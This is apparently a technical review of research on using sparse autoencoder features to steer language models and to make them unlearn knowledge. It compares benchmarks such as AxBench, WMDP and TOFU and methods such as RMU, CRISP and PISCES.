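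Steering a feature too weakly has no effect, and steering it too strongly makes the text incoherent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example with a feature for hair and the prompt "She saw a". At low strength, Gemma 2 2B continued with a woman in the distance, as it did with other features at low strength. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it repeated "hair" over and over.

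The worked example suggests why. Clamping feature 3 at 400 gives (241.1, 320), which points almost exactly along direction 3. Most transformers rescale the vector before each layer reads it, so feature 1's contribution of 1 shrinks to almost nothing. In a real model, information about the prompt and the sentence's grammar would shrink in the same way.

No single steering strength suits every feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found that some features begin to affect the text only at a coefficient of 10 or more, and that small changes in strength can have disproportionate effects. Finding a good strength usually means generating text at many values and rating it, although methods such as ESSI choose one automatically.

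*Look Before You Steer* (2026) tried to save some of this work by using only the SAE's weights. It found that the strength a feature needs is partly predicted by how close other decoder directions are to the feature's own. The rank correlation was as strong as −0.546 on Gemma 2 models but only −0.266 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the weights helped predict whether a feature could steer at all, but not how much strength it needed. Users would still have to test the strength, though they could start with more promising features.

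### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares SAE steering with other ways of controlling a model. It uses the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers of each. For each layer, it takes 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels, so every concept comes with a feature that is supposed to match it.

The task is to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into the answer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of test prompts for chatbots, and generated answers of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering factors. They used five instructions to choose the best factor for that concept and the other five to test it. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions:

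- Concept: does the answer include the concept?
- Instruction: is the answer related to the instruction?
- Fluency: does the answer read well?

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score runs from 0 to 2 and is 0 if any rating is 0. Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen later published illustrate this. With an alcohol feature clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. This answer got 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a China feature clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The guide got 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so its score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

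Most of the competing methods learned from 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. One of them is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of further training. It leaves each of the model's original weight matrices W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, LoRA trains only 32,000. The table gives the scores of the main methods.

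| Method | How it works | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average of all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another language model writes a prompt asking for the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the weights | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation vector without the concept from the average with it | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
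| SAE feature | Adds the decoder direction of the feature with that label | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by examples | Adds the decoder direction of the feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Trains one direction only to detect the concept | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE features. Even the difference in means, which only subtracts one average from another, scored higher than SAE features. Clamping scored lower than addition, averaging 0.088, though its scores were about twice as high on the 9B model as on the 2B model.

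Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. In later layers, the concept rating mostly kept rising with strength, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so very strong steering there produced answers that neither followed the instruction nor expressed the concept.

The benchmark tests the labels as well as the features. If a feature's label is wrong, the judge looks for a concept that the feature doesn't represent. The other methods are unaffected because they learn from examples written for the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract properties.

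Better matching alone did not improve steering, however. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature whose activity best separated examples with the concept from those without it, the average AUROC for detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. The linear probe was excellent at detection but worse than the SAE at steering. Apparently, steering with a direction that detects a concept does not always make the model write about that concept.

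### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad and colleagues based their reply to AxBench on the difference between input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, and output features, which mainly affect what the model writes next. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most, which they identify using the VocabProj method.

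The input score compares these tokens with the text that activates the feature. Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia and note the token in each one on which the feature is most active:

input score = number of these tokens among the 20 promoted tokens / number of these tokens

The output score measures what happens when the feature is strengthened. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," once normally and once with the feature's activation raised by ten times the highest activation of any feature. Each time, Arad and colleagues find which of the 20 promoted tokens ranks highest in the model's prediction and calculate:

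P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with the edit − P without it

Suppose the vocabulary has 250,000 tokens and the edit raises the probability of "hair" from almost 0 to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token. P is then about 0.8 with the edit and almost 0 without it, so the output score is about 0.8. The exact rank matters little for tokens near the top, because the first factor is close to 1 for all of them.

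The hair feature had an output score of 0.808 and an input score of 0. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Strengthening it never produced sensible text about anything primary. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high in the last third. Features in between tended to have low scores on both. Few features scored highly on both, and those that did often made the model produce words associated with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature that promotes "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

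They then steered with features above different output score thresholds and counted how many of the promoted tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens of text. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 for all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 for features scoring at least 0.9. Choosing equally small sets of features at random made no real difference to the average. Some of the increase is a result of the method, because the output score and the count both depend on the same 20 tokens.

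AxBench is a more independent test because its judge checks the output for the concept named in the label. The table gives Arad and colleagues' scores on Gemma 2 9B after they removed features with output scores below each cutoff.

| Lowest output score kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
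| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as nearly threefold, but they are comparing their filtered scores with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. At layer 31, most of the difference between the two papers' scores was present before any filtering.

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores are higher than AxBench's because of different instructions or an unstable judge. They also used a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge. The order of averaging may also have contributed. They average each rating over the test answers and then take the harmonic mean, while AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one answer gets 2 for concept and 0 for instruction, another gets 0 and 2, and both get 2 for fluency. Both answers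 score 0 under AxBench's method, but the averaged ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it is risky to compare these results with AxBench's published scores for LoRA or ReFT-r1.

The filter also removes the concepts that belong to the rejected features, whereas the other methods had to handle all 500. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that SAE features steer much better when they have a measurable effect on the output. The filter may reject the feature for a concept that someone needs. Checking a feature takes about six seconds on one graphics processor, so checking a dictionary of 16,000 features takes a little over a day.

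### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix the feature labels. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". Their pipeline matches features to these tags without using a language model to write descriptions.

For each post, it calculates the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, the feature counts as predicting the tag. The pipeline tries thresholds from 5% to 95% and keeps the one with the best calibrated F1 score:

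F1 = 2TP / (2TP + *w*FP + FN)

*w* = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number where it wrongly predicts the tag, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. The ordinary F1 score has *w* = 1 and tends to be higher for common tags. The calibrated version corrects for this, making scores comparable across tags.

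For a tag on 1% of posts, *w* is about 10. A feature that finds 60 of 100 tagged posts and wrongly picks out 10 others has an ordinary F1 of 0.71 but a calibrated F1 of 0.46. This heavy penalty on false positives favours high thresholds, so a feature has to be active on much of a post to count. Jørgensen and Hansen think this helps because users often leave out tags for topics they mention only briefly.

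The pipeline then discards tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the pairs on AxBench's task with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, clamping each feature at 20 strengths from 100 to 575. They had developed the method on layer 32 with seven of the forums, so they used layer 17 and the other four forums to check whether it worked more widely.

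On several forums, steering scored close to the roughly 0.6 that LoRA had reached in AxBench. It still scored below prompting overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the concept rating. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench, so the improvement did not come simply from a more lenient test.

Part of the improvement in steering came from choosing better features. The features the pipeline selected steered better than random ones, even with their old Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score from the pipeline made little difference, which is surprising given how much it mattered in Arad and colleagues' results. This may be because a feature active throughout posts about a topic is more likely to represent the topic than to represent a single word.

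One choice that affects the comparison with AxBench is the steering strength, which Jørgensen and Hansen tuned separately for each feature. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it for each concept in AxBench. The real difference is how much data was used to choose it. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 instructions, repeatedly choosing the strength on 15 and testing it on the other five, while AxBench chose it on only five. Jørgensen and Hansen's choices should be more reliable, which would raise their scores somewhat.

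The concepts matter more, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only tags for which their pipeline had found a well-matched feature, while AxBench sampled labels without checking that they described their features accurately. The tags are also simpler than many Neuronpedia labels, and prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts. LoRA probably would have too, but nobody trained it on the tags, so its only score is from AxBench's concepts. The study therefore gives good evidence that a dictionary's best features can steer well, and much weaker evidence that features are as good as LoRA for a concept chosen in advance.

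The method also failed on another model: Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope's SAEs.

The language model used as a judge adds some noise to all these scores. It gave 0 for concept to an answer, produced with an ornithology feature, that described Walt Disney as a plain bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. It also gave 0 for concept to an answer in Spanish produced with a feature for Spain. In a trial, Danish students tended to give higher ratings than the judge on some questions, but the trial was too small to show whether the judge's scores are biased toward one steering method.

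Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and do not recommend it for products, where prompting is likely to remain better. They see it as more useful for testing feature labels. A feature labeled "baseball" might activate on posts about baseball because of some quirk of the forum, but if strengthening it makes the model bring up baseball in unrelated answers, the label is probably right.

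### Do interpretable features steer better?

If labels and steering both depend on a feature matching a concept, dictionaries with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs. They trained 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six L0 levels from about 50 to 820. Each SAE had about 16,000 features.

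Wang and colleagues gave each SAE an interpretability score, which is a form of the detection score for labels, and an AxBench-style steering score for 100 of its features. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is, ignoring ties, the share of SAE pairs that both scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

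The link between interpretability and steering was stronger for sparser dictionaries. τ was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and slightly negative but not clearly different from zero among those with 520 or more. However, Jørgensen and Hansen found that Gemma Scope dictionaries with low and high L0 steered about equally well. Interpretability may therefore predict steering better in sparser dictionaries, even if those dictionaries don't steer better.

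Wang and colleagues suspected that including features with no effect on the output made the link look weaker than it was. They strengthened each feature and measured the change in how concentrated the model's next-token prediction was on its most likely tokens. They kept the features that produced the largest increases or decreases. The table compares the steering scores of features selected this way with those of features selected by Arad and colleagues' output score.

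| Features used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in prediction | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Both ways of selecting features helped on all three models, which supports Arad and colleagues' main point with newly trained SAEs. The advantage of the new measure is less certain. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the scores in the table give improvements of 13% to 41%. They also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which could inflate the results. A large change in the prediction may also be unrelated to the concept, since a strong enough random direction can disturb a model too.

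After selection, the link with interpretability disappeared. The τ between an SAE's interpretability score and its percentage gain from selection was −0.069, with a confidence interval that included zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not matter for the features that steer best, and may even be a disadvantage. But percentage gain also depends on the starting score, because an SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve. The scores also describe whole dictionaries, so they don't show whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than a vaguely labelled one in the same dictionary.

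Steering with a clearly labelled feature can still have effects that the label doesn't predict. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steering with a feature labelled as mentions of tennis produced text about other sports. Users who want reliable control should test a feature's effect on the text directly rather than rely on its label or interpretability score.

Changing how SAEs are trained might help close the gap between what features describe and what they do. Wang and colleagues suggest training SAEs partly for control. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes a similar change. It drops the goal of reconstructing activations and instead trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer, starting from the model's output and working backwards.

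### Prompting and side effects

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares ways of adapting models, still rates the reliability of SAE steering as mixed and cites AxBench for the claim that simpler methods beat it. The paper rates SAE steering higher on reversibility, since removing the edit restores the original model.

Steering with many features at once may work better. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with 100 Gemma Scope features and scored higher than a prompt in five of seven test settings. The steering scores are the best across a range of strengths, counting only those that kept the answers in the required format. Reporting the best score favours steering, because a prompt has no strength to adjust. The study also used its own task, so its results do not overturn AxBench's ranking.

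Most of these tests also check only whether the answer contains the concept, stays on topic and reads well. A model could pass all three while becoming worse at arithmetic or more willing to answer harmful requests. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured such side effects for several kinds of activation steering. Methods that beat prompting on existing benchmarks did not always beat it once side effects were counted, and stronger steering generally did more unintended harm. Methods that learn their edits from data tended to balance the intended effect against side effects better than those that do not.

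## Can features be used to remove or change what a model knows?

Steering usually makes a model write about something. Developers may also want to remove knowledge from a model, such as private details about a person, a copyrighted text or dangerous technical information. Researchers call this unlearning.

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) separately measures four things a good edit has to do. The model should fail questions about the target. It should still answer other questions, including those on closely related topics. It should still write fluently and follow instructions. Finally, the knowledge should stay gone when someone rewords the question or trains the model a little further. This last requirement is the hardest to check, because a model that gives wrong answers may still contain the right ones.

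Some edits change a model's activations while it runs, and others change its weights. An activation edit is easy to undo, but anyone who has a copy of the weights can also undo it, so it can only protect a model that people use through a company's servers. A change to the weights stays in every copy of the edited model.

### Suppressing features while the model runs

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) ran an early test of SAE features for unlearning in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The chat version of Google's first-generation Gemma 2B answered 44% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

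They began with one feature that is active on text about evolution and natural selection, and one question that the model answered correctly with a probability above 99%. Whenever the feature was active, they clamped it to a fixed value. Clamping it to 0 (ablating it) made no noticeable difference. Between −10 and −15, the right answer began to lose probability to one of the wrong answers, and by about −20 that wrong answer had a probability above 99%. Scores on unrelated questions did not fall until the value went below −30.

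Ablation probably failed because the rest of the activation vector still carried enough information to answer the question. Clamping the feature to −20 removes it and also pushes the vector in the opposite direction, by almost twice the feature's highest activation on the benchmark (10.9). This is closer to steering the model away from a topic than to deleting knowledge from it.

To forget more questions, Farrell and colleagues suppressed 10, 20 or 50 features at once and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU is a fine-tuning method, so it changes the weights. It uses text about the topic to forget and other text to retain, and minimises:

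loss = ‖**h**(forget) − *c***u**‖² + α‖**h**(retain) − **h**₀(retain)‖²

Here **h** is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer, **h**₀ is what that vector was before training, **u** is a random direction and *c* sets its length. The left-hand term replaces the model's activations on the forbidden topic with a vector that is meaningless to later layers. The right-hand term keeps activations on other text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

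On the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,000 features, the SAE edits could lower WMDP-Bio accuracy about as far as RMU did. They harmed answers about history, geography and other unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the editing method would have to improve before the approach could compete.

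Another experiment tested whether the features' directions mattered. The original features still detected the topic, but the edit pushed the model's activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. This made forgetting much weaker on Gemma 2 2B, but random directions worked just as well as the original ones on the older Gemma 2B. The edit may therefore have simply disrupted the older model whenever the topic came up.

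RMU has a similar weakness. After RMU, Gemma 2B answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. Farrell and colleagues also cite work that recovered much of an RMU model's lost knowledge by removing one direction from its activations. They did not try to recover knowledge from their own edited models, but they point out that the knowledge is still in the weights.

### Conditional clamping

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (March 2025), Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues tried to reduce the side effects by making the edit less often. They reported that most features in their Gemma Scope dictionary are rarely exactly zero, so a rule that clamps a feature whenever it is above zero acts too often. This is surprising, because a JumpReLU SAE should set most features to zero on any token.

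Clamp Prime clamps the chosen features only when their activations exceed a threshold slightly above zero. Refusal Clamp uses ten features as detectors. If the activation of any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature, which Neuronpedia labels as refusal, to −500.

To combine forgetting and retention in one score, they calculated how much of the model's accuracy above guessing survives an edit:

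retention = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), up to a maximum of 1

score = retention on safe questions × (1 − retention on WMDP-Bio)

The table gives the best result for each method on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. MMLU is a standard test of knowledge in many subjects, and the experiments used four of them.

| Method | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
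| No edit | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.807 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.796 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.823 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest score, but it reduces the model's above-chance accuracy on safe questions by about 12%, while RMU doesn't reduce it at all. Someone who cares mainly about side effects would still choose RMU. Why Refusal Clamp works is also unclear. If the refusal feature is labeled correctly, pushing it to a large negative value should make refusals less likely, so the method may lower accuracy by disrupting the model rather than by making it refuse.

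In one preliminary attempt to recover the knowledge, Khoriaty and colleagues searched for a string of text that, when added to a WMDP-Bio question, would make the model answer correctly. Both the RMU model and the Refusal Clamp model kept producing gibberish. The attack was probably too weak to prove much, as they acknowledge, because stronger attacks have broken established unlearning methods. Anyone with the weights could also switch the clamp off.

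### Forgetting one person

Biology is a broad topic with many features of its own, but a request under privacy law is more likely to concern one person, and ordinary dictionaries are bad at separating one person from another. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) tested this in *Neuralyzing the Trace* using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. Features from a standard SAE that were active on those authors were also active on the others, so suppressing them damaged the model's knowledge of both groups.

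Part of the cause may be the SAE's training goal. If an activation vector is a sum of uncorrelated components, the reconstruction loss is:

loss = Σⱼ Eⱼ(1 − Cⱼ)

Eⱼ is the average squared length of component *j*, which Zehavi and colleagues call its energy, and Cⱼ is the share of that energy the SAE captures. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions left in the activations for the forgotten authors. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background lowers the loss over three times as much as capturing the entire target. Training therefore only weakly favors giving one author a separate feature.

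The SCALPEL method trains a new SAE with an added contrastive loss. It rewrites the facts about each author in many forms. The loss rewards feature activations that are similar across tokens about the same author and different from those for tokens in text to retain. With a standard SAE, the five most selective features for an author were on average 1.9 times as active on that author as on the background. With SCALPEL, they were 24.5 times as active.

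SCALPEL subtracts the contributions of the selected features when the model runs. On three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, it made the models forget authors with much less damage than a standard SAE did, and it was competitive with RMU. The weights stay the same, and Zehavi and colleagues do not claim to have deleted anything from them. Each set of people to forget needs its own SAE, so SCALPEL loses a main advantage of public dictionaries.

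### Fine-tuning with features as a guide

Features can also guide changes to the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, altered RMU in two ways. They first found the features most active on the text to forget, relative to the text to retain, and those least active on it. The decoder directions of each group define a subspace, meaning all the vectors that one can build from those directions. Their loss is:

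loss = ‖**h**(forget) − **c**‖² + α‖**h**(retain) − **h**₀(retain)‖² + λ‖**δ**‖²

The vector **c** is random, as in RMU, but lies in the subspace of the least active features. **δ** is the part of the weight change that lies outside the subspace of the most active features, so the added penalty discourages changes unrelated to the topic. The method computes the two subspaces separately, so they need not be at right angles.

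The forgotten topic was computer security, covered by the WMDP-Cyber part of the benchmark, and the model was again the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
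| Steering with one SAE feature | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Subspace-guided projection | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

Subspace-guided projection scored 3.2 points lower than RMU on the forgotten topic, but both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the gap is weak evidence that it removed more knowledge. Its smaller drop on GSM8K is the more useful difference. Steering with one feature ruined the model, but this is a weak version of SAE unlearning, since other studies suppress several features and choose the steering strength more carefully.

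Wang and colleagues tested whether rewording the questions, for example as role play or as part of a story, would bring the knowledge back. The steered model's accuracy rose to between 33% and 42%, about the same as before any edit. With subspace-guided projection, accuracy stayed at or below 25% on all four kinds of rewording and averaged 2.8 points lower than with RMU. They did not test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

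*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to stop activating particular features. It counts how many tokens activate each feature in the text to forget and in the text to retain, and selects the features with the largest difference. Of these, it keeps the ones whose total activation is also much higher on the text to forget. LoRA training then lowers these features' activations on that text while keeping the model's activations on the retained text close to their original values. To keep the model fluent, a third term in the loss also preserves its activations on 20 harmless sentences related to the topic.

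Ashuach and colleagues compared CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains a model so that its predictions on the topic resemble those for a harmless alternative. They tried 200 settings of each method and chose the best using separate validation questions. The table gives the results for WMDP-Bio. "Related biology" refers to high school and college biology questions. Fluency is scored from 0 to 2 on text written about the topic.

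| Model and method | WMDP-Bio | Related biology | MMLU | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no edit | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 | 56.6 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 | 33.9 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 | 52.5 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no edit | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 | 54.4 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 | 22.1 |
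| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 | 51.9 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 | 56.7 |

CRISP kept almost all of the model's knowledge of related biology, while RMU lost 7 to 9 points. CRISP's main drawback is reduced fluency, which fell by more than a third on Llama. When given the start of a harmless sentence about the causes of cancer, Gemma kept repeating one sentence after RMU, but continued sensibly about DNA mutations after CRISP.

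The overall score is the harmonic mean of forgetting, the two kinds of retained knowledge, fluency and whether the text stays on topic. It is a lenient measure of unlearning, because the unedited model scores higher than RMU and ELM in this table. The differences were smaller on WMDP-Cyber. CRISP lowered Llama's accuracy from 41.0% to 29.4%, but its overall score was barely above the unedited model's (61.7 against 61.3). On Gemma, the unedited model scored higher than all three methods.

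CRISP also depends on the dictionary's features separating the target topic from other topics well enough. Two of the features it chose in Gemma had Neuronpedia labels about flowers and financial crises, but were also active on text about the target topic. Suppressing them could therefore affect more than that topic.

Ashuach and colleagues leave attempts to extract the knowledge to future work. Such attempts matter here because training only requires certain features to be inactive. It could meet this requirement by moving the same information to directions those features do not detect.

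### Removing features from the weights

PISCES, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, edits the weights without any training. The output of an MLP layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

MLP output = a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + a₃**v**₃ + …

The activations *a* depend on the text, but the vectors **v** are rows of a weight matrix. Because the layer's output is built from these vectors, an SAE trained on those outputs can also split each vector into features. PISCES finds features for a concept with VocabProj, which identifies the tokens a feature promotes, and a person checks them. PISCES then finds the vectors that contain these features most strongly, sets the features to a negative value in each, and puts the rebuilt vectors back into the model.

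Suppose a baseball feature has a strength of 4 in the vector that contains it most strongly, and PISCES edits every vector where the feature is at least half that strong. In a vector where its strength is 3, an edit strength of 1 would change it from 3 to −4. PISCES doesn't edit the other vectors because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error, and these errors add up.

The test covered 11 concepts, including Harry Potter, on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether further training restores the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned each edited model on text about the concept, after removing any passages that contained answers to the test questions. If accuracy still rises, the model cannot have learned the answers from this text, so much of the knowledge must have remained in the model after the edit. The table shows each score as a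 percentage of the unedited model's score. MEMIT is a method for editing individual facts.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Instructions and fluency | Target after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 99.4 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
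| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 88.5 | 100.8 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 65.4 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally before retraining. After it, the RMU model regains nearly all of its original accuracy and the PISCES model about two thirds. On Gemma, MEMIT resists retraining as well as PISCES does, but it damages the model so much that the model may be unable to answer much of anything. PISCES is therefore the most durable of those methods that leave the model usable. But half or more of the original accuracy returned after retraining, so PISCES had not removed most of the knowledge in any strong sense.

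PISCES's results depend on the feature dictionary. Concepts that closely matched features, such as golf and baseball, were easier to erase. Across the 11 concepts, the correlation between how well the features matched and how much accuracy remained was −0.72. Erasing concepts that needed many features caused a greater loss of general knowledge. PISCES also cannot erase a concept if the SAE has no feature for it, and it does not address anything stored in the attention layers.

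### Choosing where to edit

In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (May 2026), Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues used features to add a skill rather than remove one. They fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 4B on 3,865 number theory problems, then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get the change that training made, called a task vector. They tested two ways to use Gemma Scope 2 when adding this vector back to the original model.

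They used the features in two ways. One was to choose which layers to edit. They divided each feature's average activation on number theory by its average on other subjects, then scored each layer by the highest ratio among its features. They applied the change at 80% strength to the 14 of 34 layers that scored at least 4. The other use was to filter the change. In the same layers, they kept only the part that lay along the decoder directions of features specific to number theory.

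| Edit | Number theory accuracy | Subjects significantly improved, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | – |
| Whole change, all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 |
| Filtered change, chosen layers | 33.9% | 0 |
| Whole change, chosen layers | 39.4% | 5 |

The filter removed most of the benefit, though it did not make the model significantly worse than before. On number theory itself, the gap between 39.4% and 33.9% falls just short of significance by Lei and colleagues' test (z is about 1.9; the threshold is 1.96). On algebra and pre-algebra, z is 2.5 and 2.7, so the whole change does seem better than the filtered one.

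This happened because the filter left only about 2% of the change by size. A dictionary 16 times as wide left 3.5% and did no better. Lei and colleagues argue that decoder directions are a poor filter for task vectors because they describe what activations contain, while a task vector describes how the computation changes. PISCES suggests a limit to this argument, because it finds useful features in MLP output weights. But PISCES only has to remove what the features describe, whereas a filter also discards everything they miss. The filtered edit was also so small that it could hardly have had much effect, and it might behave differently if scaled back up to the original size.

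The evidence for choosing layers is promising but narrow. Raising the cutoff from 4 to 4.5 left 11 layers, and no subject improved significantly, while simply choosing middle layers improved three. The study compared editing strengths on the test problems themselves, which may inflate the best result a little, although strengths from 70% to 110% all worked well. It covers one model and mainly one skill.

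### Replacing one fact with another

Suppressing a topic does not determine what the model will answer instead. To replace a fact, an edit has to produce a particular new answer, however the question is worded, and leave other facts unchanged. ROME and MEMIT, which do not use SAEs, already aim to do this. They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and change MLP weights so that the subject and relation lead to a new object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used MEMIT only to erase concepts, a task for which it needs a list of every fact to change. Its low scores on that task therefore do not show how well it replaces a single fact.

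For SAE features, the closest result in these studies comes from the single question on which Farrell and colleagues clamped the evolution feature. The model became almost certain of one wrong answer rather than guessing, and it stopped giving the right answer in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options. For other questions and features, the number of orders affected ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues note that an edit might destroy information, which should lead to guessing, or replace it with something else, which should lead to a consistent wrong answer. They could not tell which was easier to achieve or more desirable.

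This is still far from replacing a fact, because nobody chose the new answer. It appeared once the clamp was strong enough, and the answer options were already in the prompt. The other SAE methods described here suppress a topic, except for that of Lei and colleagues, which adds a skill through ordinary fine-tuning.

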